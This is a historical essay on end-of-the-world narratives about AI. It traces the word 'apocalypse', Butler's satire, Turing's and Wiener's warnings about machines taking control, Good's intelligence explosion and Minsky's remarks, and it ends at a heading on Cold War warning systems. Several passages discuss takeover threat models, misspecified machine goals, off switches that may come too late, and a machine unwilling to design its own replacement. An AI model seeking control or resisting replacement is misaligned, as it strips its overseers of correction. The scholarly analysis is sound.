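# End-of-the-World Narratives about Artificial Intelligence: Their Origins and Effects

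## What apocalypse meant, and how it came to mean catastrophe

End-of-the-world narratives about artificial intelligence are accounts, some fictional and some offered as forecasts, in which machines destroy humanity or take control of its future. They are about as old as the electronic computer. Scientists, novelists, film-makers, journalists and the heads of AI companies have told them, often using words and images from religion or the nuclear arms race. Bleich and Star reported in The Conversation that in 2023 three large American newspapers linked the word "apocalypse" more often to AI than to nuclear war.

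Where the fear came from and whether it is justified are separate questions, since a fear can have odd origins and still be correct, but people who discuss these narratives tend to confuse the two. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) keeps them separate. The essay places AI at the end of a long line of feared catastrophes, after nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming. It argues that this history suggests a common pattern in how such fears spread, but that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs its own assessment.

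### From uncovering to Revelation

The Greek verb *apokalyptein* joins *apo*, "away", to *kalyptein*, "to cover", and means "to uncover", with no suggestion of disaster. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates imagines someone who wants to judge a man's health and, having seen only his face and forearms, asks him to uncover his chest and back as well. Socrates then asks the sophist Protagoras to uncover more of his thoughts.

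The word's link with the end of the world comes from Revelation, the last book of the New Testament. The book's first word in Greek is *apokalypsis*, which there means the disclosure of God's plan, including torment for sinners and the return of Christ to save the faithful. English writers were using the word as the book's name before the twelfth century, according to Merriam-Webster, and for revelation in general by the late fourteenth. The sense of a violent end of the world came much later. The Online Etymology Dictionary, in *Origin and history of apocalypse*, gives its date as "by 1940", though some dictionaries trace it to the nineteenth century. Patheos' *AI and the Apocalyptic Imagination* points out that the *Oxford English Dictionary* gave "apocalyptic" a sense close to "cataclysmic" only in a draft addition of March 2008. Lexicographers usually record a sense some time after it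 has become common, so the 2008 entry is poor evidence of when people began using the word that way.

### The plot of a classical apocalypse

"Apocalypse" is also the name of a kind of ancient writing. In the 1970s the biblical scholar John J. Collins and a group of colleagues surveyed all the texts from about 250 BCE to 250 CE that could reasonably be called apocalypses. Drawing on that survey, *Apocalypse* (Collins, 1979) defines an apocalypse as "revelatory literature with a narrative framework", in which an otherworldly being, most often an angel, passes a revelation to a human. The revelation discloses a reality beyond the ordinary one, which includes both a future salvation at the end of time and a supernatural world that already exists.

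The definition is a modern tool that the ancient authors did not know, as Bible Odyssey's *What Is an Apocalypse* notes. It covers parts of Daniel and 1 Enoch as well as Revelation, but it left out the texts' purpose. In the 1980s other scholars proposed adding a clause, which Just presents alongside the original, saying that an apocalypse is meant to interpret the present in light of the supernatural world and the future, and to influence how its audience behaves.

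Put the most familiar features in order and they make a plot.

1. The present world is corrupt. Evil powers hold it, and the faithful suffer under oppressors.
2. A seer receives a disclosure. Behind ordinary events, forces of good and evil are at war, and the end is near.
3. A crisis follows, as persecution or as upheavals in nature and history.
4. God judges. In the sixth chapter of Revelation kings, generals and slaves hide in caves and beg the rocks to fall on them.
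5. A renewed world replaces the old one, and the chosen live in it, some of them raised from the dead. Millenarianism, the expectation that a perfect age will soon replace the present one, takes its name from the thousand-year reign of Christ in Revelation.

In the classical apocalypse, human beings cannot change the course of events and can only prepare for it. The end brings justice and redemption, so it is good news for a believer in distress. *Two Concepts of Apocalypse and Apocalyptic History Today*, by the historian of ideas Torbjörn Gustafsson Chorell (2024), describes this kind of apocalypse as something to hope for.

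The five steps are a simplification. No ancient text contains every feature on Collins's list, and the type with a grand review of history, from which people usually generalise, accounts for only about a third of the Jewish apocalypses written under the names of ancient figures. Collins later acknowledged, in *The Genre Apocalypse Reconsidered* (2016), that genres have blurred boundaries. Still, every work that he and his colleagues counted as an apocalypse in their 1979 survey includes salvation, while only some include the destruction of the world. Some, such as Plato's myth of Er, a tale of a journey through the afterlife, deal only with the fate of individual souls. The modern meaning of the word keeps the destruction but has lost the salvation that all these works shared.

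### Byron, Mary Shelley and an end without a judge

The loss is already visible in English literature of the early nineteenth century. In *Darkness*, a poem of 1816, Byron imagines the sun going out. He wrote it in the "year without a summer", after ash from the eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia had dimmed skies around the globe, as *The Radical Challenge of Mary Shelley's The Last Man* recounts. Like a traditional apocalypse, the poem opens with a vision: "I had a dream, which was not all a dream." People burn palaces and huts for light, then forests. They fight over food and eventually eat one another. The last two inhabitants of a great city, who are enemies, meet at the embers of an altar, revive the flame, see each other's faces and die of the sight.

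Byron keeps only the crisis and the outward form of the disclosure from the five steps. No angel explains the dream, and no judge separates the righteous from the wicked. Nothing comes afterwards, and in the last line darkness is the universe.

Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* followed in 1826. A plague kills humanity at the end of the twenty-first century, until only the narrator, Lionel Verney, remains. At the start of the third volume, Verney lists the signs that ought to accompany such an event: the tempest, the thunderbolt, the shout of heaven, the earthquake. He then says, "No! none of these things accompanied our fall!" It is spring, the trees are in leaf and the birds are singing. In *A Woman Out of Time*, an essay on the novel, Solnit observes that the plague is natural, not a punishment, that there is no sign of the Last Judgment, and that the rest of life continues to flourish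 without people.

The prophet in Shelley's novel is a fraud. Verney calls him an "impostor-prophet" in the Standard Ebooks text, and some of the survivors follow him and stay in Paris when the others leave. The novel still includes a disclosure, but in its frame. As Gadpaille (2022) describes it, an unnamed person of the nineteenth century finds the scattered fragments of an ancient prophecy and pieces them together, so the whole story is a revelation of the future, though it saves nobody. The critic Morton Paley (1989) described this change in the title of his essay on the book, "Apocalypse without Millennium".

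The literary scholar Eva Horn, in *The Last Man*, a chapter that shares its title with Shelley's novel, traces the "birth of modern apocalypse" to the poet Byron, the German novelist Jean Paul and the painter John Martin. She calls the result an apocalypse without God. In her account, such stories appeal because modern dangers are often diffuse and hard to perceive, and a story about the last man turns them into a definite event that readers can picture and perhaps prepare for. The historian Jonathon Catlin, in *Catastrophe Now*, a review of her book, objects that stories of one great future disaster draw attention away from slow harms already under way, and asks for whom life is already catastrophic. Critics of extinction warnings about AI make much the same complaint.

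Writers imagined worldwide catastrophe long before the public feared it, though in Byron and Shelley the cause is nature rather than any invention. According to Palladium's essay, there was no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation until just after the First World War, when machine guns and aircraft led people to expect even worse weapons. The historian François Hartog, whom Gustafsson Chorell cites, also dates a "stunted and wholly negative" idea of apocalypse to the years after that war. This is fairly consistent with a dictionary date of 1940 for the catastrophic sense, although such a date shows only that the sense existed by then.

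### Whether the meaning narrowed

Bleich, who studies press coverage, and Star, a scholar of apocalypse in the ancient world, argue in The Conversation that the meaning of "apocalypse" has expanded from an exclusively religious idea to one that includes nuclear war, climate change, COVID-19 and AI. The history described here suggests instead that the meaning has narrowed.

Bleich and Star are right that the word "apocalypse" now covers a wider range of events. It once belonged to God's plan for the world, and now it applies to almost anything that might wreck the world. But its meaning has also narrowed, since, as they note, secular uses rarely include redemption and treat an apocalypse as something to avoid. In the older sense, an apocalypse is a revelation of hidden things, usually including the end of the present order and the coming of a better one. In the current sense, it is a catastrophe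 that ends the world or civilisation, with no promise of renewal.

The older sense has not died out. Bleich and Star cite a Pew Research Center survey of December 2022 in which 39 per cent of the Americans polled believed they were living in the end times. For some believers, that prospect includes the vindication of the righteous. Folger (2024), in *The Anthropocene and Its Ends*, notes that "apocalypse" as unveiling has also come back in stories about uncovered conspiracies. Hope also remains in secular forecasts. According to a review in Soziopolis' *Bücher zur Apokalypse II*, Hauke Riesch finds that predictions of the end regularly come with "a note of hope or optimism" about how to prevent it or about the new order that might follow.

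Riesch's observation needs a more exact account of what was lost, because most secular warnings still contain hope. In Revelation the good comes through the end of the world and after it, whereas in these warnings it lies in preventing the end. A person who holds the secular hope therefore has reason to act, while the classical believer could only get ready.

Gustafsson Chorell considers this difference too large to call a "narrowing". The German scholar Klaus Vondung had called the modern idea a "docked" apocalypse, one that keeps the destruction but cuts off the rebirth. Gustafsson Chorell replies that the fear of nuclear winter or a ruined climate is a separate concept, closer to the fear of an asteroid, and only superficially like the biblical plot. Earlier apocalyptic believers thought the world was not worth saving, but people who fear these modern catastrophes want to preserve it because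 there is nowhere else to live.

The choice between these views affects how we explain fear of AI. If the modern idea is a truncated version of the religious one, that fear may seem to be a leftover of Christianity. If it is a separate idea, the Bible explains little beyond some of the imagery. The history of the word cannot settle the question, because a word can acquire a second sense whether or not the second idea grew out of the first. AI may also fit neither view well, since some forecasters promise a transformed and far better world as well as warning of ruin. The Patheos essay argues that fear has displaced hope in talk about AI, but it rests mainly on one documentary, *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), which cuts from a quotation from *Frankenstein* to a Terminator's foot crushing a skull. A single film can illustrate the pattern but is not enough to establish how common it is.

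### The hazards of calling a secular fear apocalyptic

Around the mid-twentieth century, scholars such as Eric Voegelin and Norman Cohn described Nazism and communism as apocalyptic religion in political form. In *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, Ben Jones (2022) revives two objections from the 1960s that he thinks the field has mostly ignored. Judith Shklar pointed out that communism never promised eternal salvation, which she considered essential to millennial belief. She also thought that historians of ideas learn more from distinctions than from resemblances. Hans Blumenberg argued that people often attack modern ideas by claiming they have religious roots, which makes the ideas look illegitimate.

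Jones also explains why the reasoning is faulty. A text influenced by a religious apocalypse will contain similar images, but similar images don't prove that influence. A wet driveway doesn't prove that it rained, since someone may have left a sprinkler on. His best example is the October 2001 speech in which President George W. Bush announced strikes on Afghanistan and said that terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". Two scholars connected this to the caves of Revelation 6. Jones prefers the simpler explanation that the Taliban often hid in caves.

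Jones's remedy is to claim religious influence only where a secular writer explicitly mentions apocalyptic texts, figures or concepts, as Friedrich Engels did when he praised Thomas Müntzer, an apocalyptic preacher of the Reformation. Jones accepts that this test will miss some real influences, but says we cannot know where there is no explicit mention. Shelley's novel meets the test better than Byron's poem. Her narrator recites the signs of the last days in order to deny them, and a false prophet draws some of the survivors away. Byron's poem mentions an altar and some holy things, but its darkness might have come from a dim summer caused by a volcanic eruption.

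The same caution applies to AI. Someone who warns that machines may kill everyone could be thinking of Revelation, Hiroshima, or an argument about machines that draws on neither. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has compared the hopes of AI researchers with those of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Such a comparison can show that the two are alike, but it is harder to prove that one came from the other. Collins said that similarity does not necessarily imply a historical relationship even among the ancient texts he studied, which are far closer to one another.

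Blumenberg's worry about weapons also applies here, because calling a warning apocalyptic makes the person who gave it sound irrational without answering the argument. Palladium's list of predicted catastrophes that never happened is a fair reason to be suspicious of how such fears spread. It is weaker evidence against any particular fear, partly because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

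### Frames, and what the evidence can show

A label such as "apocalyptic" has some of its effect as part of a frame, a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some of its features and so suggests what the problem is and what should be done. Suppose a company is about to release an AI system that writes and runs its own software, and its engineers cannot fully explain how the system reaches its decisions. One journalist might write that humanity is losing control of its machines and may not get a second chance. Another might write that a company is about to sell a product it does not understand. Both could be accurate. The first account presents a danger to the species, and the natural remedy is to halt the work. The second blames the company for endangering customers and bystanders, which suggests inspections and lawsuits instead.

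Finding out whether the choice between such frames changes anything takes more than one kind of evidence. Old texts and dictionaries can show when a word or an image was in use. An early computer scientist who names a novel as a source gives direct evidence of influence, which a resemblance alone does not. Interviews with AI researchers can show what they believe now. The record of real failures in Cold War warning systems can show that some of the fear had grounds outside fiction. Films show which images of the end were in circulation, but not what audiences thought of them.

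Press counts measure how often journalists use a word, and surveys record what people say they expect. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers need to assign different messages to people at random, and most experiments that do this measure only people's first reactions. Political cases cover years and real decisions, but so much happens at once that it is hard to tell whether a metaphor led to a law. Forecasters' arguments for and against extinction depend on facts about AI systems that a history of the fear cannot provide.

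## What the first computer scientists wrote about machines taking control

Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work laid the foundations of computing, and Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the science of control, both referred to the Victorian satirist Samuel Butler in two of the best-known early warnings about thinking machines. These references meet Ben Jones's standard for claims of influence, which requires an explicit mention, but they are to a satire about evolution rather than to the Book of Revelation.

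### Butler's letter to a New Zealand newspaper

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the young Butler under the pen name "Cellarius". The letter applied the theory of evolution to machinery. Butler wrote that all machines descend from the lever, and that human use selects among them as nature selects among animals. Some keep useless remnants of earlier forms, such as the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once broad and flat so that the pipe could stand on a table without marking it. Butler concluded that people are creating their own successors, because they keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves.

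These successors keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs. They kill no one and treat people kindly, because they need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. Butler thought the machines would be in serious trouble if humanity died out. In his account people lose their supremacy, but he suggests that they may be more comfortable without it.

In the last paragraph of his letter, Butler demands a "war to the death" against every machine. He adds that anyone who calls this impossible has proved that the enslavement has already begun. This reasoning leaves no room for objection, and the letter also jokes about courtship between steam engines, so it is hard to take at face value. Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country that has banned machinery. According to Sci Phi Journal, the narrator risks a trial there for possessing a watch.

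### Turing's two warnings of 1951

Turing (1951) spent most of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on whether a machine could learn to think. He imagined a machine that would record its past choices and their results, and a schoolmaster who would train it with two keys, one standing for pleasure and the other for pain. Turing presented the paper on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester in which a panel discussed the guest's talk.

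Turing waited until the final paragraph to assume, "for the sake of argument", that such machines were possible and ask what would follow. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably soon outstrip human powers. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should "therefore" expect machines to take control sooner or later, and referred his listeners to Butler's *Erewhon*.

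The argument behind Turing's "therefore" has a large gap. He gives reasons to think the machines would be able to take control, but none to think they would try to or that people would hand it over. He also doesn't say what they would do with it. He writes dryly, predicting opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs and reassuring them that they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines.

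In another talk that year, Turing discussed a threat to human pride. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him as saying that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting off their electricity when it mattered, the human species would "feel greatly humbled". Turing called this a danger that could cause anxiety, but Wilks's quotation leaves out how far away Turing thought it was. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* reports that he called the prospect "remote" and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. The article follows this directly with his sentence about machines taking control, as if he had said both together, but that sentence comes from the *'51 Society* talk, in which he gave no date.

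### Wiener's argument, step by step

Wiener had been writing about the social effects of automatic machines for longer than anyone else discussed here except Butler. *Cybernetics* (1948) covered control and communication in animals and machines, and *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) discussed the new machines' effects on society, including unemployment. He made his case about losing control most concisely in a December 1959 lecture to American scientists, which *Science* published in May 1960.

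In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute the common assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that someone has not put into it. People inferred from this that a machine's makers can always step in and change what it does. Wiener complained that many had therefore "pooh-poohed" the danger and flatly contradicted Butler.

Wiener began his argument with the claim that machines learn strategies their makers did not foresee. His example was programs that play checkers. The simplest kind scores each legal move by adding up weighted factors, such as the pieces gained or lost and their freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also pauses periodically to work out from past games which weights went with winning, then continues with those weights. After ten to twenty hours of this, the machine could beat the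 person who had programmed it, so the programmer can't have foreseen all its moves. Wiener admitted that the machine was still clumsy in the endgame and that chess machines played only at a fair amateur level.

The second step concerns speed. Wiener allowed that people may be able, in principle, to understand any machine they build, but they may not manage it before the machine has finished its task. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than they are. He compared their position to that of a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall, and to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand up because the muscles and tendons send back no information about the body's position. Like the patient's muscles, an off switch works, but the people in charge may not know until too late that they should use it.

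The third step is that the goal programmed into a machine may not be what its owner wants. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

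Wiener's argument is strongest when its three steps are taken together. Harm is most likely when a machine has a badly stated goal, pursues it in a way nobody foresaw, and leaves people too little time to intervene. Surprising behaviour does little harm if someone has time to correct it, nor does speed if the goal is right. How often the three conditions coincide depends on the particular machine, and Wiener did not try to estimate it.

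### The war game and the sorcerer's apprentice

Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. He thought engineers would quite likely use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and that simpler automatic devices were probably already in use in that field. A checkers program learns from a record of games, but no record of nuclear wars exists, and gathering an adequate one would probably wipe out humanity. The designers would therefore have to train the machine on a war game, as armies train officers, and a war game needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins under the rules but sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

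The catastrophe comes from an error that people make in the scoring before the war begins, and it requires no rebellion or malice. Four years later, in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener warned again of a computer that would "win the war technically and destroy everything". He said there were no experts in atomic war because nobody had experience of it. He wanted systems that would work out the consequences of pushing the button in various circumstances and, above all, advise when not to push it.

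Wiener used tales of magic to make two points in his 1960 paper. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to carry water, cannot stop it and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener first used the story to make his point about time, saying that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's library for the right spell. He then grouped it with other tales in which magic carries out requests exactly as worded. In one of these, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

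Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune* magazine, drew a different lesson from the apprentice story than Wiener did. He set it beside Frankenstein's monster as an expression of an age-old fear that "man's arrogant mind will overleap itself". Burck read the story as a punishment for pride, while Wiener thought the fault lay in the instructions, where an engineer could look for it. When a text about computers mentions the apprentice, readers can't tell from the image alone which argument the writer is making.

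Wiener's paper also compares machines to slaves, but this argument is weaker. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and that the two are not fully compatible. Clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, he reasoned, so the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines improve. The comparison is weaker because a slave has wishes of his own before anyone enslaves him, whereas the checkers program had none, and nothing in Wiener's three steps would give it any.

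### God, golems and gadget worship

Wiener's last book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, dealt directly with religion. The title refers to the golem, a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend. Wiener asked whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature. The Book of Job and *Paradise Lost* both describe such a contest, since in orthodox Jewish and Christian belief God made the Devil. Wiener reasoned that the contest is real only if God's power has limits and he might lose. An inventor who builds a learning machine and plays checkers against it becomes a creator in a small way, and some inventors had lost to their machines.

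This book is weak evidence that religious dread shaped the fear of machines, because Wiener's stated purpose was to use "the limited analogies of cybernetic situations" to throw some light on religious ones. He admitted that he would have to force religion into his frame to do so. The scriptural contest he chose was Job's, which involves no end of the world.

In public, Wiener was also less fatalistic than his examples suggest. He told U.S. News & World Report that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", the habit of worshipping gadgets and leaving decisions to them. He said that if machines ever proved smarter than people, the result would be humanity's suicide rather than its assassination by machines. He doubted that machines would learn more than people for a long time, "if ever", and thought a robot takeover would remain science fiction unless people chose to leave everything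 to machines. But he compared the knowledge of how to build computers to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate, because nobody can give it back. The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whether anyone should halt computer technology. Fano answered that one can't stop a river from reaching the sea, but one can build dams.

### Good's intelligence explosion

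Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war and later advised on the film *2001*, thought that the machines might save humanity. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, one of his first statements of the idea, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race". He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

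Three years later, the outlook was mainly hopeful. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at much greater expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively. Good wanted a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, the two might meet at a summit conference and decide to join, which he called a possible route to world government. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

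*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the famous version of the argument. Good drafted the paper in 1963 from talks of the previous months. It opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The argument comes a little later, in a passage that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces in full:

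1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

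The definition does not show that anyone can build such a machine. Good addressed that elsewhere in the paper, in a reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence when people could already make human brains by having children. Good answered with a guess about costs. If someone could build a machine of ordinary ability, he thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence.

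The fourth step is also weaker than "unquestionably" implies. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so that the process slows down instead of exploding. Good had considered this in 1962, when he conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely. An editor of the same volume added in a note that some scientific problems might delay even a very capable machine for a long time. The third step is only about what the machine *could* do. Good had noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and his solution was to let it improve itself, for example by growing larger.

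Good's proviso leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved, because he did not explain how to make the machine docile. He expected the machine to tell people how to control it, but they can rely on that advice only if it is already docile when they ask.

### What quotation did to Good's meaning

Writers about AI constantly quote this passage, often only in part. The journalist and film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, says they almost always omit both the paper's opening sentence and the proviso. This is his impression, not a count, but examples are easy to find. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, an online collection at organism.earth, keeps the opening sentence but puts a full stop after "ever make", removing the proviso without marking the cut. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*,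 keep the proviso and move directly from it to machines that threaten human survival. Vernor Vinge reused the passage in *The coming technological singularity*, the essay that made "Singularity" a common word for what follows the explosion.

Without the proviso, Good's passage becomes a promise that people will never need to invent anything again. Without the opening sentence, it reads as a detached forecast or a warning, though Good was urging people to build the machine soon. With both gone, "the last invention" can even suggest that nobody will be left to invent anything, when Good meant that people would no longer need to. Barrat's headline changes the meaning in this way, though his own account of the missing lines corrects it.

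Good adopted the darker reading decades later. In 1998 he wrote a short third-person biography of himself for an award ceremony. Nobody read it aloud there, but his assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat. In it, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper as his words during the Cold War and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. Rough Type's *The last invention* also reads the original sentence as written "in the shadow of the bomb", which fits Good's account. Judging by his own texts, Good first saw two possible outcomes, then argued for building the machine, and only much later expected the worst, so his pessimism of 1998 should not be read back into 1965.

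### Minsky, pets and the Dartmouth proposal

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supposedly said of intelligent machines, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The source is *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine of 20 November 1970 about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The article also quotes Minsky as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive at the machines' sufferance.

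People seldom quote the condition that comes before the remark. Darrach was discussing a computer that runs a nation's economy or its nuclear defences and puts its own efficiency above its ethical duties. It was Darrach, not Minsky, who wrote that such a machine could destroy the social order or "destroy man". Darrach also reported that Minsky and a colleague, Seymour Papert, believed people would have to solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of anything essential. Minsky did not think an off switch would be enough. He said that switching off a system that runs a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the Russians were only about three years behind.

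Darrach's account is careless. He calls Turing "Ronald", misspells the name of the robot Shakey, and says it has an "ego". The contents page of Life (1970) announced the article as the "fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own", so the magazine had a reason to prefer the most alarming lines. The article also has Minsky predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and Minsky later maintained that *Life* had misquoted him. His objection was to the timetable, so it doesn't show that Darrach invented the remark about pets, but it is a reason to treat the wording as a reporter's version of a conversation. The comparison is at least as old as Butler's horses and dogs, though nothing in the article indicates that Minsky took it from Butler.

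Fifteen years earlier, Minsky and three others had written the proposal for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. The proposal does not discuss machines taking control. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and hoped that a chosen group could make a significant advance in a single summer. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the topics included creative thinking by computers, and an addendum covered playing chess and proving theorems. He adds that the world had only a handful of digital computers at the time, none with more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory for running programs.

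The same people expressed both high hopes for AI and fears of disaster. Minsky, who helped write the Dartmouth proposal, told Darrach that computers could "rehumanize" people by freeing them from routine work, but also that he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon of the danger. Good's hopes and fears both rested on his prediction that machines would soon improve themselves very quickly, so someone who expects AI to progress slowly has less reason for either.

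### How apocalyptic these texts are

Good comes closest to the older sense of apocalypse, in which a better order replaces the present one. In his paper, humanity is in danger, a machine could save it, and a transformed world would follow. He called the machine a "deus ex machina", the god lowered onto the stage in ancient drama to resolve a plot, and in the 1965 paper he added that Man would probably construct it "in his own image", an echo of Genesis. But he used these phrases half in jest, and they come from the theatre and the creation story rather than prophecies of the end. He also wanted someone to pay for a computer, rather than waiting for God to act as believers in Revelation do.

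Wiener's war game is apocalyptic in the current sense because it could end in the destruction of a country or of everyone. The weapons would do the killing, so a computer that played only checkers would pose no such threat. Butler and Turing describe machines taking over from humans, who survive with less power or less pride, and this barely fits even the loose modern meaning of "apocalypse".

*What Was Artificial Intelligence?* argues that bold predictions of salvation or doom made AI seem to have a destiny of its own and drew attention away from the military, political and economic interests behind it. In this account, the scientists presented themselves as "apostles" of a higher power. That description fits Darrach's article fairly well but hardly fits Wiener, who kept telling his audience that the responsibility was theirs.

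### The trouble with collecting prophecies

Turing's warning is one paragraph at the end of a talk about learning, and most of Good's paper is a theory of how the brain stores meaning. Anyone who reads only the warnings, one after another, will think that the founders of computing dreaded their machines. Later writers have encouraged this impression by collecting such passages, as Muehlhauser (2012) did in a timeline of early ideas about the risks of AI. A list like this is useful for finding texts, but it can't show how common the fear was, because the compiler looks for warnings and passes over the papers that contain none.

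The scientists who gave these warnings thought few others shared their concern. Wiener complained that many people dismissed the danger, and Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point "outside of science fiction". Good recalled in 1962 that most scientists of Turing's day did not believe intelligent machinery was feasible, which left them no reason to fear it. Darrach reported that even in 1970 many computer scientists regarded talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla". People who give warnings may exaggerate how far others ignore them, but Darrach had no such motive, and playing down the alarm would have weakened his story.

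Few computer scientists put this fear in writing, but it was already familiar to magazine editors by 1964, when *Fortune* and *U.S. News & World Report* both ran features on the subject. To estimate fairly how common it was among the scientists, we would need to sample the whole technical literature of the period, including conference papers on programming and circuits that nobody now quotes. The famous warnings also represent fewer independent judgements than they seem to, because Turing and Good had talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where they played chess together.

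## Nuclear warning systems and the idea of a machine that ends the world

In 1960, when Wiener warned that engineers might let learning machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, the United States Air Force was already using computers to track bombers and guide fighters towards them. Those computers did not learn, and they were used to defend against an attack. But in later systems, a decision to fire nuclear missiles could begin with an electronic display, and several times the display was wrong. These errors gave people grounds to fear that a machine's mistake could end the world, whether or not they had read Butler or Revelation.

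### From a radar signal to an interception

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and it had bombers that could reach the United States over the Arctic. George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), visited an Air Force radar station and was appalled by its leftover Second World War equipment and barely trained operators. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of Valley's efforts, says in its history of the project that the main difficulty was tracking low-flying bombers. They could pass under the radar beams, so the radars had to stand close together, and only a computer could combine so many signals while the aircraft were still in the air. When Valley telephoned computer manufacturers, they dismissed him as a crackpot. He then found a fast enough computer at MIT, called Whirlwind, which its sponsor was about to abandon.

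The system that came out of this was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. It worked as follows.

1. A radar detects an aircraft and automatically sends a report by telephone line to the nearest of 24 direction centres.
2. A computer there combines the reports from several radars and works out where the aircraft is going.
3. Operators watch the tracks on their screens. They point a light gun at an aircraft on the screen to give it an identification number.
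4. The centre alerts headquarters, air bases and missile batteries, and shares its data with neighbouring centres.
5. It assigns fighters to the target and keeps sending them its latest position until they reach it.
6. The fighter crews report what happened, so that the centre can send more aircraft or missiles if necessary.

Each SAGE computer weighed 250 tons and contained 49,000 vacuum tubes. It consisted of two machines so that the system could run continuously, and both were down for maintenance at once for less than four hours a year on average. The whole project cost more than the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* points out that by the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles, so its value was questionable.

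### Minutes instead of hours

A bomber takes hours to cross the Arctic and can turn back, but an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour and cannot be recalled. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the missile-warning radars that the United States built in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning. Satellites that detected the heat of a launch later raised this to 25 to 30 minutes, but the warning for a missile fired from a submarine near the American coast was only three to seven minutes.

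Launch on warning is a policy of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands, so that the enemy can't destroy them on the ground. The National Security Archive (2019) has published documents from the long American argument about this policy. Around 1960, government analysts thought it essential not to fire missiles in response to a false warning, because nobody could call them back. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, told a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes was long enough to assess a warning, consult the president and launch. But a witness later recalled McNamara telling a general that he and Kennedy would never launch on warning, even if they had to build 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived an attack.

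The option of launching on warning entered the American war plan in the late 1970s. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, supported it because he thought the Soviet Union would be less likely to attack missiles that might be launched before its own arrived. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, argued in the autumn of 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the missiles were under attack. He added that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. President Reagan's policy was to leave Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would launch on warning, but not to rely on doing so.

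### The false attack of 9 November 1979

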